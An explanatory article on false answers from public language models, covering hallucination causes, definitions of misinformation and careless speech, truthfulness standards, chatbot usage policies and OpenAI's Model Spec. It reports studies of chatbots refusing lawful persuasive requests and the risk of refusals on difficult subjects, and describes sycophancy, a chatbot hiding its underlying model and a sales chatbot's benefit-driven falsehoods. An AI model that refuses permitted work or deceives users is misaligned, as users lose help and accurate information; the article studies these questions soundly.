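# Content rules, user-shaped policies and accuracy checks for public language models

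## What a public language model is and where its answers can be controlled

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. A public language model is one that anyone may use, whether it is run by a company, as ChatGPT is by OpenAI, or by a public body. People ask these models about medicine, law, news and elections, and some of the answers are false. Whoever runs such a model has three main ways to prevent this. They can write content rules, which state what the model may, must or must not say. They can give users, or a sample of the public, a part in writing or applying those rules. They can also run accuracy checks, which compare an answer, or a single claim in it, with evidence. How much each method can do depends on how the model produced the answer.

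### How a language model produces an answer

Developers first gather an immense number of documents from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. In the next stage, pre-training, the program predicts the next piece of text in billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it (its "weights") to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts. Nobody marks the statements in this text as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pre-training supplies only examples of fluent language, and the program has to approximate their overall pattern.

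The first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant, since a likely continuation of a question is often another question. Later training, called post-training, teaches it to answer. In one common method, people write good answers for the model to imitate. In another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the kind they preferred more likely. Developers can reward correctness directly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, but most questions from the public can't be checked this way.

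ChatGPT is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. Among the parts added to the models, the system prompt and retrieval matter a good deal for accuracy. The system prompt is text that the operator puts before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. Retrieval means fetching documents when the user asks a question, often through a web search, and giving them to the model to answer from. The model receives the system prompt, the documents and the question as one long text, and its answer is a likely continuation of that text.

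### Two senses of "public"

A model can be public because the public may use it or because a public body runs it. The second sense is narrower. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines "public AI" as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) instead emphasizes accountability to the public, open access to the underlying computing power, data and models, and a clearly defined public purpose. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for official guidance, is a straightforward example of a publicly run system.

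In other, mixed cases, one body makes the model and another operates the chatbot. Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the open model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that runs on Apertus, belongs to a separate partnership called Current AI, and EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* makes clear that the university does not operate it. There are also public agencies that offer chatbots running on a private company's model. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) objects that this leaves public services dependent on systems outside national or institutional control.

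The case for publicly run models is mainly about control and access. *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (Sanders, Schneier and Eisen, 2024) argues that a public option would guarantee everyone access, let the public oversee decisions such as what data to train on, and set a standard that private services would have to beat. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) adds that companies can withdraw today's free models at any time, and that a downloadable model is of little use to people who lack the computers to run it. It also accepts that public projects can be slow and open to capture by special interests. These arguments give reason to expect fewer false answers only insofar as outsiders can inspect a publicly run model and find its faults.

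In either sense of "public," a public model's errors do more harm than the same errors from one person, because a chatbot can repeat a wrong deadline to everyone who asks, while a clerk would mislead only the people in one queue. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI at the start of 2026. In the United States, about half of adults used chatbots by June, and roughly a quarter used them daily, according to Pew Research Center figures in *AI and Elections* (States United, 2026). Surveys find that only a small share of American voters knowingly ask chatbots about politics and elections (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026), though 60 percent of Americans report reading AI summaries of search results. Even a small share of the electorate is many people, and *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026),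 written on the eve of the November midterms, puts the number in the millions.

Wrong answers are even more harmful when they come from a government chatbot, because users have little reason to check them elsewhere, whereas they can check a company chatbot's answers with the government. Vincent and colleagues note that the public body may also take on legal liability for what its service tells people, though how liability would apply to some of these uses was unsettled when they wrote.

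### One question, from the user to the answer

Suppose that on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US general election of 3 November, someone types, "Can I still register to vote?" The right answer depends on where that person lives. The US Election Assistance Commission lists the rules by state. Kentucky closed registration on 5 October, 29 days before Election Day, so the answer there is no. Massachusetts keeps it open until 24 October, 10 days before, so the answer there is yes. In Minnesota the deadline for registering online or by mail has passed, but voters can still register at the polling place on Election Day. North Carolina's deadline was 9 October, but people who missed it may still be able to register in person during early voting, according to the State Board of Elections page *Voter Registration Deadline*. North Dakota doesn't require voters to register, according to the federal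 page *Voter registration deadlines*.

The developer or the operator can intervene at six points to change what the user reads: the training data, the later training, the system prompt, the retrieved sources, the guardrails and the notice shown to the user.

The first two controls, the training data and later training, are applied before the user asks the question. The training data will include many years of election pages, news stories and forum posts from all fifty states. Developers can add or leave out sources, but this is a slow and imprecise way to fix one deadline, since a change to the data has no effect until the next round of training. Later training affects the model's habits more than its facts. For example, developers can reward an answer that first asks which state the user lives in over one that confidently names a date.

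The operator can influence a model's answers through the system prompt, without retraining the model. In a sentence or two, the prompt can supply today's date and instruct the model to ask for the user's state and link to the election office. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (Mushkani, 2026) tested how much prompts can change a model's output. The study gave one model the same fifty short cases about the use of streets and public space, and changed only the prompts. The model chose a compromise in 24 percent of cases with a prompt by a single author, and in about half with prompts from a collection that community groups had helped to write. Because the study used only one model and fifty cases, which depended more on values than on facts, the size of the effect may not carry over to questions about election deadlines.

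Next the system may search the web, perhaps using the user's location, and give the model a few pages. The operator can leave that search open or limit it to approved sites. If the search returns a Kentucky page for a user in Minnesota, the model may well accurately repeat the wrong state's rule.

A guardrail is a separate filter that screens the question before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. For this question, it might keep the model from answering and show a link to the state's election office. Guardrails and system prompts are often part of the consumer product, not the model, so programmers who reach the same model through its developer interface may get a different answer. De la Fuente and colleagues list this among the limitations of their tests.

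The last control point is the notice, which is whatever the screen shows around the answer, such as a warning that it may be wrong, the date of a source or a link. Alpha Chat, for instance, has a view that shows each tool as the system uses it. If the answer gives a wrong deadline, a notice cannot correct it and can at best prompt the reader to check.

**LLM Civic Discourse**, a research primer on how models handle politics, gives a similar list and treats a model's political output as the result of its developer's decisions. But the "developer" may be several parties. Mushkani warns that in public contracts the provider may control the weights and a contractor the prompts, while the public institution gets only the outputs, with no record of what produced them. A city in that position controls hardly any of the six points, even though the chatbot carries its name.

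### Why models produce false answers

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's explanation, proves that some hallucinations would appear even if every sentence in the training data were true. The proof relates generating statements to an easier task, judging whether a given statement is valid. Any base model can be used for this task by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this task, measured on an equal mix of valid and false statements. This holds when plausible wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right.

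A model learns to judge spelling well because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern distinguishes a stranger's birthday from the other 364 dates. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the share that a base model gets wrong should be at least the share that occurs exactly once in its training data, because the number of facts seen once is a good guide to how many the data missed entirely. Much local election information is of this kind, such as the opening hours of one county office.

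Later training reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but it also rewards guessing. Most of the tests developers use to compare their models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure outscores an equally able one that admits uncertainty. Human judges can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) observes that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is unsure, while *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of them on every input. These positions are closer than they sound, because the proof counts any mismatch with the true answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

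Outdated knowledge is a simpler problem. A model's weights don't change after training, so they don't reflect later events. Until 2024, Minnesota required the witness for an absentee ballot to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary; now any adult US citizen can be the witness. In June 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues found chatbots still giving the old rule.

Those chatbots had web search switched on, which introduces the next cause, bad retrieved sources. Even official sites can supply these, because they keep old PDFs and pages from earlier elections online, and a search can return them as readily as current ones. Even a well-kept page can be hard to verify. The EAC's entry for Indiana, for example, lists its last update as November 2024, and its deadline may still be right, but the date alone isn't enough to confirm it. Propagandists can also create bad sources deliberately, targeting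 topics with little authoritative material so that searches find theirs.

The user's question can also contain the error. A Minnesotan who writes on 20 October, "Now that registration has closed, how do I sign up for next year?" wrongly assumes that registration has closed. An answer about next year would be accurate in each sentence but could still lead that person to miss the chance to vote. Training on human preferences makes this worse, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes. The resulting tendency to put agreement with the user ahead of accuracy is called sycophancy.

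A false answer often doesn't reveal which of these causes produced it. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* reported that in 2024 several chatbots wrongly said Nevadans would be unable to register in the weeks before Election Day, although Nevada had allowed same-day registration since 2019. The chatbots could have drawn on outdated web pages or confused Nevada with the many states that do close registration early. Comparing models helps a little. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked six models how long Arizona voters have to fix a signature that officials cannot verify, five gave a deadline that a newer law had replaced for 2026, which suggests that current information was hard for any of them to find. The models differed widely in accuracy on Ohio and North Carolina, so the errors there more likely came from the weaker models themselves.

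## When an answer counts as spreading false information

Anyone writing a rule against false answers, or measuring how well a model follows it, has to first decide which answers count. The usual terms don't settle this because several depend on what the speaker intended, and it is doubtful whether a language model intends anything.

### Kinds of false information

A falsehood is a statement that isn't true, whoever makes it and for whatever reason. "Nobody in Minnesota can register to vote on Election Day" is a falsehood whether it comes from a clerk, a prankster or a chatbot. Calling a model's plausible falsehood a hallucination doesn't imply a motive either.

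Misinformation and disinformation differ in motive. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) takes its definitions of both from the European Union's Democracy Action Plan. Misinformation is false or misleading content that someone shares without harmful intent, such as a rumour passed on to relatives in good faith. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive people or to gain money or political advantage, and that may harm the public. The same story can be both. If a propagandist invents and spreads a story, a chatbot finds it in a web search and repeats it, and a user forwards the answer to friends, only the propagandist has spread disinformation.

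In the ordinary sense, a speaker lies by saying something they disbelieve in order to deceive. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, the models of their day had, so in *Truthful AI* they redefined a lie by an AI as a false statement that some process has strongly selected because it benefits the speaker, with little or no selection for truth. One way to test for this is to imagine that the facts were different. Suppose a shop's chatbot falsely calls a hat waterproof. The statement is a lie in this sense if the chatbot would have made it whether or not the hat kept out rain, but would have stopped once the claim no longer helped sales. Training a model to maximise sales or clicks could produce such lies without anyone at the shop asking for them or the developer knowing.

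Wachter and colleagues use the term careless speech for a broader class of bad answers. The answer has to respond to a request for facts, and an average user must have reason to take it as correct. It also needs at least one of seven faults:

- a false or invented statement
- sources that represent only one viewpoint where there are several
- missing context that the reader needs
- no sign of uncertainty where the evidence is thin
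- no references
- references with no real connection to the text
- an inaccurate summary of a source

In December 2023, Microsoft's Bing was asked why prosecutors had indicted the former British prime minister Boris Johnson. No prosecutor had indicted him, but Bing invented a scandal and linked to a general *Financial Times* story about the troubles of Johnson and Donald Trump.

Wachter and colleagues ascribe no intent to models and attribute the carelessness to the provider, whose design decisions lead to the faults. They distinguish careless speech from what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who wants to convince and doesn't care whether the words are true. They think this would describe a model that developers had left entirely unconstrained. In practice, developers train models partly for accuracy, so the indifference to truth isn't complete.

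| Term | What it covers | Does it depend on intent? | Can a model's answer qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | Any untrue statement | No | Yes |
| Hallucination | A plausible falsehood from a model | No | Yes |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content that someone shares without harmful intent | Yes, harmful intent must be absent | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Disinformation | False or misleading content that someone spreads to deceive or to gain | Yes | Only through a person who uses the model for that purpose |
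| Lie (ordinary sense) | A statement that the speaker disbelieves and makes to deceive | Yes | Doubtful |
| Lie (Evans and colleagues) | A falsehood selected for the speaker's benefit | No | Yes |
| Careless speech (Wachter and colleagues) | A seemingly factual answer with one of seven faults | No | Yes |

### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues looked for a standard that outsiders could check. They rejected a rule against harmful falsehoods because an investigator would have to trace the consequences of each statement, and many people never find out they were misled. They also considered an honesty rule, under which a system never states what it does not believe. Enforcing it would require some way to read a system's beliefs, and a developer could escape it by building a system too opaque to inspect. A system that gains from a falsehood could even satisfy the rule by coming to believe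 it. They compare this to a company that lies through an honest spokesperson, who sincerely repeats something that other staff know to be untrue.

They therefore settled on truthfulness, which concerns only the match between statements and the world. In logical notation, a perfectly truthful system satisfies

∀S (states(S) ⇒ true(S)),

which means that every statement S it makes is true. An honest system satisfies ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S)). A system that never answers anything satisfies both formulas, so developers also have to aim for useful answers.

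Because no real system can be perfectly truthful and no judge knows every truth, Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised as such. Judges may use all the evidence they have, including evidence that came to light later, to decide whether a statement is likely to be false. To decide whether it was negligent, they consider only the information the system had or could easily have looked up, plus any its developer should have given it. They also compare the system with what AI in general could do at the time, because companies would gain by releasing weak systems if a system's own weakness excused it.

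One test of negligence is to compare a system's answer with what similar systems would say in the same situation. Suppose a sales chatbot claims that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light when they block only UVB, one band of it. If nearly every comparable chatbot would have been more accurate or admitted ignorance, the claim was negligent. This test fails when most systems make the same mistake. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues asked about Arizona's signature deadline gave the superseded one, so none of the five would have counted as negligent when compared with the others. Evans and colleagues foresee this problem and suggest that judges could build AI systems for comparison, though at some expense.

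Alternatively, human judges and a set of benchmark AI systems could each score a statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The statement would be negligent if both scores fell below a threshold, which could differ between fields and rise as AI improves. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring severity as (1 − accuracy)^a, to keep many small inaccuracies from outweighing a blatant falsehood. A larger *a* gives more weight to the worst cases. With *a* = 3, a statement with an accuracy of 0.5 has a severity of 0.125, one eighth that of a completely false statement.

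### Hard cases

A requested story contains false sentences but normally misleads nobody. Evans and colleagues would have the model announce that a story follows, which changes how the reader takes each sentence. The announcement would not normally cover a falsehood told a week later. Fiction isn't careless speech either, since the user didn't ask for facts. But some requests mix fiction and fact. Wachter and colleagues had ChatGPT write a biography of one of them in the style of a pirate, and it gave the wrong birthplace. A reader would know the pirate's voice was a joke but would still take the birthplace as fact, so that detail counts as careless speech.

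Much the same applies to a persuasive essay for a false view, such as that the Earth is flat, as long as only the person who asked for it reads it. That person knows the essay argues one side, and a label at the top would make this explicit. An invented experiment inside the essay is worse, because the reader has no reason to discount it. The larger problem arises when the essay is shared outside the chat without its label. Someone who posts it to deceive others is spreading disinformation. Evans and colleagues would hold the person who instructs a system responsible in some cases, and its developer in others. A standard for answers can do little about how people use the text afterwards, so that is a matter for a usage policy, which sets out what users may not use the model for.

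A true general rule can mislead by leaving out an exception. On 20 October 2026, the deadline for registering online or by mail in Minnesota had passed, but a reader told only this could easily conclude that it was too late to vote. Such an answer is careless speech because it lacks context the reader needs. It is not a negligent falsehood, because it is true. Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they consider that duty too vague to enforce. They rely instead on users asking follow-up questions, such as whether a day's research would change the user's mind. Such questions won't help people who have no reason to suspect an exception.

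A vaguer answer, "Registration has closed," would score lower under their standard. Judges would score each reading of an ambiguous statement and weight the score by how likely listeners are to adopt that reading. Suppose nine in ten Minnesotans would think they could no longer register at all, which is false, and one in ten would think that only online and postal registration had ended, which is true. The statement's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

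An answer that gives an outdated fact is plainly false, but the blame depends on what the system could look up. A model without web access that finished training before Minnesota changed its absentee-witness rule in 2024 had no way to obtain the new rule, though its developer may be at fault for not supplying it. The chatbots that de la Fuente and colleagues found giving the old rule had web search, which makes negligence much easier to establish. All of these answers are careless speech, because the definition applies regardless of what information was available to the system.

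On a contested scientific question, judges may be unable to score an answer as true or false, but they can still assess how confident it is. Evans and colleagues give the example of whether a high minimum wage reduces employment, on which informed people reasonably disagree. They would treat a flat statement that it does not as negligent, but would allow a tentative version that mentions the disagreement. A claim can be overconfident even if it gives a probability, such as the claim that, considering all the evidence, God is exactly 72 percent likely to exist. Wachter and colleagues would also fault an answer that drew on only one school of thought.

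Evans and colleagues' standard would even allow a model to suggest that the Earth seems flat, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They accept this because a ban on unpopular views would also prevent people from challenging a mistaken consensus. They acknowledge that skilled deception might work even with caveats, and that models might fill every answer with caveats that users ignore.

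A caveat can also come too late. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August 2026, describes a case in which Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Its answer attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point* and described what had supposedly been reported. *Le Point* had never published such a story. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine and was spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. The answer didn't mention until the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", that there was no official confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays. It repeated the caution at the end.

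NPR did not count such answers as successful debunks. To qualify, an answer had to open with a correct reply or a challenge to the false premise, analyse the premise or its sources accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that did only some of these things as "muddled", a type of failure. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing but doubted that they excuse first repeating the disinformation at length. Google, whose search summaries were in the same test, disputed the method and argued that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

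Evans and colleagues would evaluate each claim in an answer separately. By that standard, Meta AI's answer fails even if late caveats count, because it falsely named *Le Point* as the source and the caveat addressed only whether the numbers were officially confirmed. A reader who stopped after a few paragraphs would also have missed the caveat.

### Who would judge

Evans and colleagues propose two kinds of institution to apply their standard. Certifiers would test a system before its release, and adjudicators would rule on statements that people challenged afterwards. Either could be an industry body, a government agency or a decentralised project like Wikipedia. Certification could be voluntary, so that companies seek it to attract customers, or compulsory within an app store, an industry or a country.

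Certifiers would need full access to the system and some assurance that the company then released the same one. They would also need very many realistic test questions. If a system produces a negligent falsehood once in a thousand answers, measuring that rate takes thousands of questions, too many to check by hand. Checking calibration would not be enough, because a system could give 90 percent confidence to nine true statements and one false one and be perfectly calibrated, even if only the false one mattered.

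Adjudicators would work with real conversations, which avoids unrealistic tests, but someone would have to record those conversations. To keep costs down, Evans and colleagues suggest automated checks for most statements and full investigations for a few. A full investigation could use a panel of experts, or a jury of randomly chosen people with enough time to learn about the issue. The automated checks would be designed to predict what a full investigation would find.

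Governments or other powerful groups could take over such bodies and use them for censorship or propaganda. Evans and colleagues raise this danger themselves, citing the Ministry of Truth in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Even a well-meaning body could do damage by entrenching a mistaken view. They mention a public health agency that wanted an AI system to tell people in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. The claim would have been hard to verify then, and an adjudicator who followed the prevailing advice might have penalised it.

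As safeguards, they would let AI systems express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat, and they would have adjudicators rely on evidence more than precedent and revisit old rulings. They would also consider having several bodies, although this would create more targets for anyone who wants to capture one. The rules would restrict only AI systems, leaving people free to say what they like. These safeguards work better for disputed claims than for well-established ones, because if a captured body ruled that a well-supported fact was false, AI systems could still mention it, but only as a doubtful opinion.

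### The argument for a legal duty

Wachter and colleagues want the law to require providers to minimise careless speech. A careless answer misinforms its reader, and they argue that many such answers together erode shared knowledge. Models favour whatever is most common in their training data, so majority accounts crowd out minority ones. Errors that people publish online can also end up in the training data of later models. Their example is the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote most of it by translating English sentences word by word with a dictionary. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots in January 2024, it likewise produced English with a comic accent.

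Wachter and colleagues concede that this gradual damage is hard to measure, but they compare it to environmental damage, which also builds up gradually and which the law still regulates. Providers already warn users to check the answers, but Wachter and colleagues consider these warnings easy to miss, especially next to marketing that presents the systems as knowledgeable. The size of the harm remains uncertain. Their evidence that models deteriorate when they learn from machine-made data came mainly from image models, and they expected the same for text but did not show it.

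Wachter and colleagues hold providers responsible for careless speech because it results from designing models with truthfulness as only one goal among several. A provider might object that it does not choose the words of any particular answer and cannot guarantee that every answer is true. Wachter and colleagues point to a 2013 ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when people typed a businessman's name. The court knew that the suggestions reflected other users' searches, but found that people expect them to have some real connection to the name, and that they came from Google's own program. The precedent is narrow, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledge. It concerned damage to a person's reputation and obliged Google to act only after a complaint. Their proposed duty would go further, but it would not require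 providers to guarantee that every answer is true.

The next premise is that existing law doesn't cover most careless speech. A May 2024 survey of EU law found duties to be truthful only in particular fields, such as advertising and research, and most other limits on speech addressed more immediate harms, such as defamation. But this gap may be deliberate. European law on free expression protects incorrect statements as well as correct ones, and the European Court of Human Rights generally declines to settle disputes about historical truth, with exceptions such as Holocaust denial. A new duty might also chill speech, because a provider that feared liability could make its model refuse to discuss difficult subjects.

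Wachter and colleagues reply that courts already let governments restrict business for the public good. The EU's highest court upheld a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible". This deals with the objection that the duty would burden companies, but not with the risk of more refusals. They warn elsewhere that models which refuse to discuss genocide or violence against ethnic groups can help erase those events from history, and a duty that encouraged refusals would add to that harm.

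Wachter and colleagues also need a standard that works for disputed questions, where there may be no agreed truth for a model to match. They propose regulating how providers support claims. Providers would have to draw on diverse and representative sources and, on especially contentious topics, consult the people affected. Someone would still have to decide which views to include. An answer about vaccine safety that gave every view equal space would be more diverse but less accurate. Wachter and colleagues reply that they are asking for rigour in how models support claims, without committing to a single authoritative body of knowledge. That standard rules out inventing evidence, but it doesn't determine how much space a minority view should get.

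The last objection is that no neutral arbiter exists to enforce the duty. Wachter and colleagues agree that no single body, public or private, should decide what is true. They want providers to report to public institutions and civil society on how they align their models with evidence, and the public to help retrain models and design guardrails, so that companies don't have sole control over the outcome. A regulator could check fairly easily whether a provider had published such a report or consulted anyone. Deciding whether a particular answer broke the rules would be much harder, since Wachter and colleagues accept that observers can justifiably disagree about whether an answer is careless speech.

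## What content rules say and who writes them

Few laws require a model's answers to be true, so the companies that make public models write most of the content rules. Governments impose some rules and press for others, and public institutions have their own documents, such as the Swiss AI Charter behind Apertus. To apply a content rule, someone has to judge what the user wants the text for, what harm it could do, whether it is true, or how the model weighed the evidence.

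### One request under four kinds of rule

Suppose a user asks for a one-page leaflet claiming that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility. Research has found no such effect.

A usage policy concerns the user's purpose. It might forbid creating misleading health information in order to spread it. A campaigner who wants a misleading health leaflet to hand out at a clinic would break this rule, but a teacher who wants a sample of propaganda for a class to analyze would not. The model receives only what the user types, however, and the campaigner can claim to be a teacher. The company can suspend the account later, but the campaigner will already have the leaflet.

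A rule about harm concerns the harm a text could cause, whoever asks for it. The leaflet could lead people to turn down a vaccine, and the teacher's copy could do the same once it leaves the classroom, so a strict rule would forbid both. Such a rule does not cover harmless falsehoods, such as a wrong date for the invention of the zip, but it can forbid true statements, such as working instructions for making a poison.

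A rule about truth forbids the model from asserting that the vaccines cause infertility. This works well when a user asks directly whether they do, because the model has to answer no. It works less well for the leaflet, because text written at a user's request isn't clearly the model's own assertion, any more than a villain's line in a story is. The rule therefore needs a further clause about persuasion on request.

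A rule about method sets out how the model should reach an answer without fixing the answer itself. It might require the model to look for the best studies, show how sure it is, and give a worried user the same facts as a sceptical one. A model that did this would also answer no to the direct question, and it would change its answer if good new studies pointed the other way. Nobody would have to keep a list of official truths. The rule gives little guidance on the leaflet, because the user hasn't asked what the evidence shows, but it would at least stop the model from inventing a study to cite.

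### What usage policies forbid

A user who reads a chatbot's terms may not find out whether they allow the leaflet. *Terms of (dis)service* (2025), written by Maria Giovanna Sessa for EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit in Brussels, compares the policies of 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-2. Sessa based the list on a selection by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. She looked for explicit references to misinformation and to related activities such as scams and impersonation, and examined how each company moderates content, takes reports from users and punishes violations.

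Some of the policies didn't mention misinformation, and those that did rarely defined it. The companies didn't make clear who enforces the rules or how long suspensions last, and they made more provision for reporting security flaws than for reporting bad content. Most told users that checking facts was their own responsibility, which EU DisinfoLab read as an attempt to avoid liability. The review used only public documents, so some companies may have clearer rules internally.

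The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates free expression, compared policies with a stricter standard. It used Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 19 allows a state to restrict speech only through a clear law, and only when the restriction is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals. The treaty does not bind companies, and the think tank counted a public, detailed policy as equivalent to a law.

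In *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024) applied this standard to six chatbots. None of the companies clearly defined misinformation and the harm they wanted to prevent. The researchers also asked the chatbots for arguments and Facebook posts on controversial but lawful positions, and most seemed to refuse more than 40 percent of the requests. The chatbots often wrote for one side of a dispute but not the other. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama called this part of their evidence anecdotal.

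In October 2025 the think tank published a larger comparison, in which Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) scored eight models on 27 questions about topics such as the company's terms, openness about training and commitment to free speech. xAI's Grok 4 scored highest, with 65 percent of the possible points, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored lowest, with 22 percent. On disinformation, they checked whether each company defined the term and explained what harm justified the restriction. Four companies gave a passable definition. None fully explained the harm, though some mentioned elections or health for part of what they banned.

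They also gave every model 64 prompts, of which 24 asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one.

| Company and model | Does the policy define disinformation? | Arguments written | Facebook posts written |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | No such policy | 100% | 100% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | No | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3.1 | Yes | 100% | 93% |
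| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 100% | 85% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 79% | 80% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | No | 100% | 68% |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 100% | 58% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-A22B | No | 75% | 40% |

These models are now more than a year old, but the results suggest that a policy's wording is a poor predictor of what the model will write. Anthropic had the most detailed definition and one of the lowest figures for Facebook posts, while Mistral AI and Meta had identical figures even though only one of them had a definition. The models also accepted a larger share of requests than in the 2024 test. Google's rate rose from 46 to 91 percent and Anthropic's from 36 to 73 percent, though the later test used more prompts.

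However, a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that its answers are accurate. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, so a model that responded with a correction lost points. A model could earn up to 16 of the 66 possible points by accepting the prompts. They also chose questions that people still debate, such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, so the test doesn't show how the models would treat a plainly false claim like the one in the leaflet. They ran each prompt once, in English.

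Even a detailed policy can be hard to apply. In September 2025, Anthropic's usage policy included "provide false or misleading information related to medical, health or science issues" in its list of misinformation. Other items concerned people who create and disseminate deceptive material, but this one had no condition about purpose. Read literally, it covers the teacher's leaflet as well as the campaigner's, and even a novel in which a quack doctor gives false advice. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms of five companies and found similar uncertainty for researchers with legitimate reasons to use the models, including psychologists and social scientists.

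### OpenAI's Model Spec

Most of the rules on truth and method are in behaviour specifications, which describe how the model itself should answer. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and dozens of employees have written parts of it, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company has also asked the public for its views.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* assigns every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. OpenAI's fixed rules rank highest, followed by the instructions of developers, who build products on the model, and then those of users. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model may drop them when the context suggests it should.

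The rule "Do not lie" is a user-level default. The model shouldn't make intentionally untrue statements, or withhold something that would materially change a person's understanding of the truth. An explicit instruction from a user or developer can override the rule, but context alone cannot. In its 2026 account, OpenAI says that a user who wants a "different factual stance" should have to ask for it, so that the change is visible.

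The truthfulness rule is therefore weaker than, say, the ban on helping to make weapons, which nobody outside OpenAI can lift. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writing satire asks for made-up government statistics, and the model supplies them. OpenAI reasons that "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth". In another example, a company has built a chatbot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep this secret. When a user asks about it, Fred may reply that it isn't sure, even though this user does expect the truth. OpenAI wants the model to follow such instructions "without trying to police the truth" and notes that a developer who misleads people may be breaking the usage policies.

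The leaflet falls between these examples. It would deceive its readers but not the person who ordered it. The default against misleading people also covers third parties, but an explicit request can override it, so the honesty rule alone doesn't stop the model from writing the leaflet. Whether the model may write it depends on OpenAI's rules about harm and its usage policies.

Other parts of the Model Spec govern how the model answers. On factual questions, the content of an answer should not change with the wording of the question or the user's opinion. The model should express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does, and be more explicit about it when a mistake could have serious consequences. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. Training models to do well on the usual tests,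 which reward guessing, would work against this ranking.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models, which now do more on their own, need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Honesty and transparency require the model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model can take a side when a user asks but should otherwise approach questions objectively.

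The reorganisation seems to change little about truth. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found the order of authority essentially the same. Users can still override user-level principles if they do so explicitly. Mowshowitz complains that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about difficult cases. With the leaflet, for instance, faithfulness to the person who wants it conflicts with preventing harm to its readers. The new text allows the model to raise consequences the user has overlooked, so the model could point out that the studies contradict the leaflet. It should not treat its prediction of what the user would decide on reflection as the user's decision.

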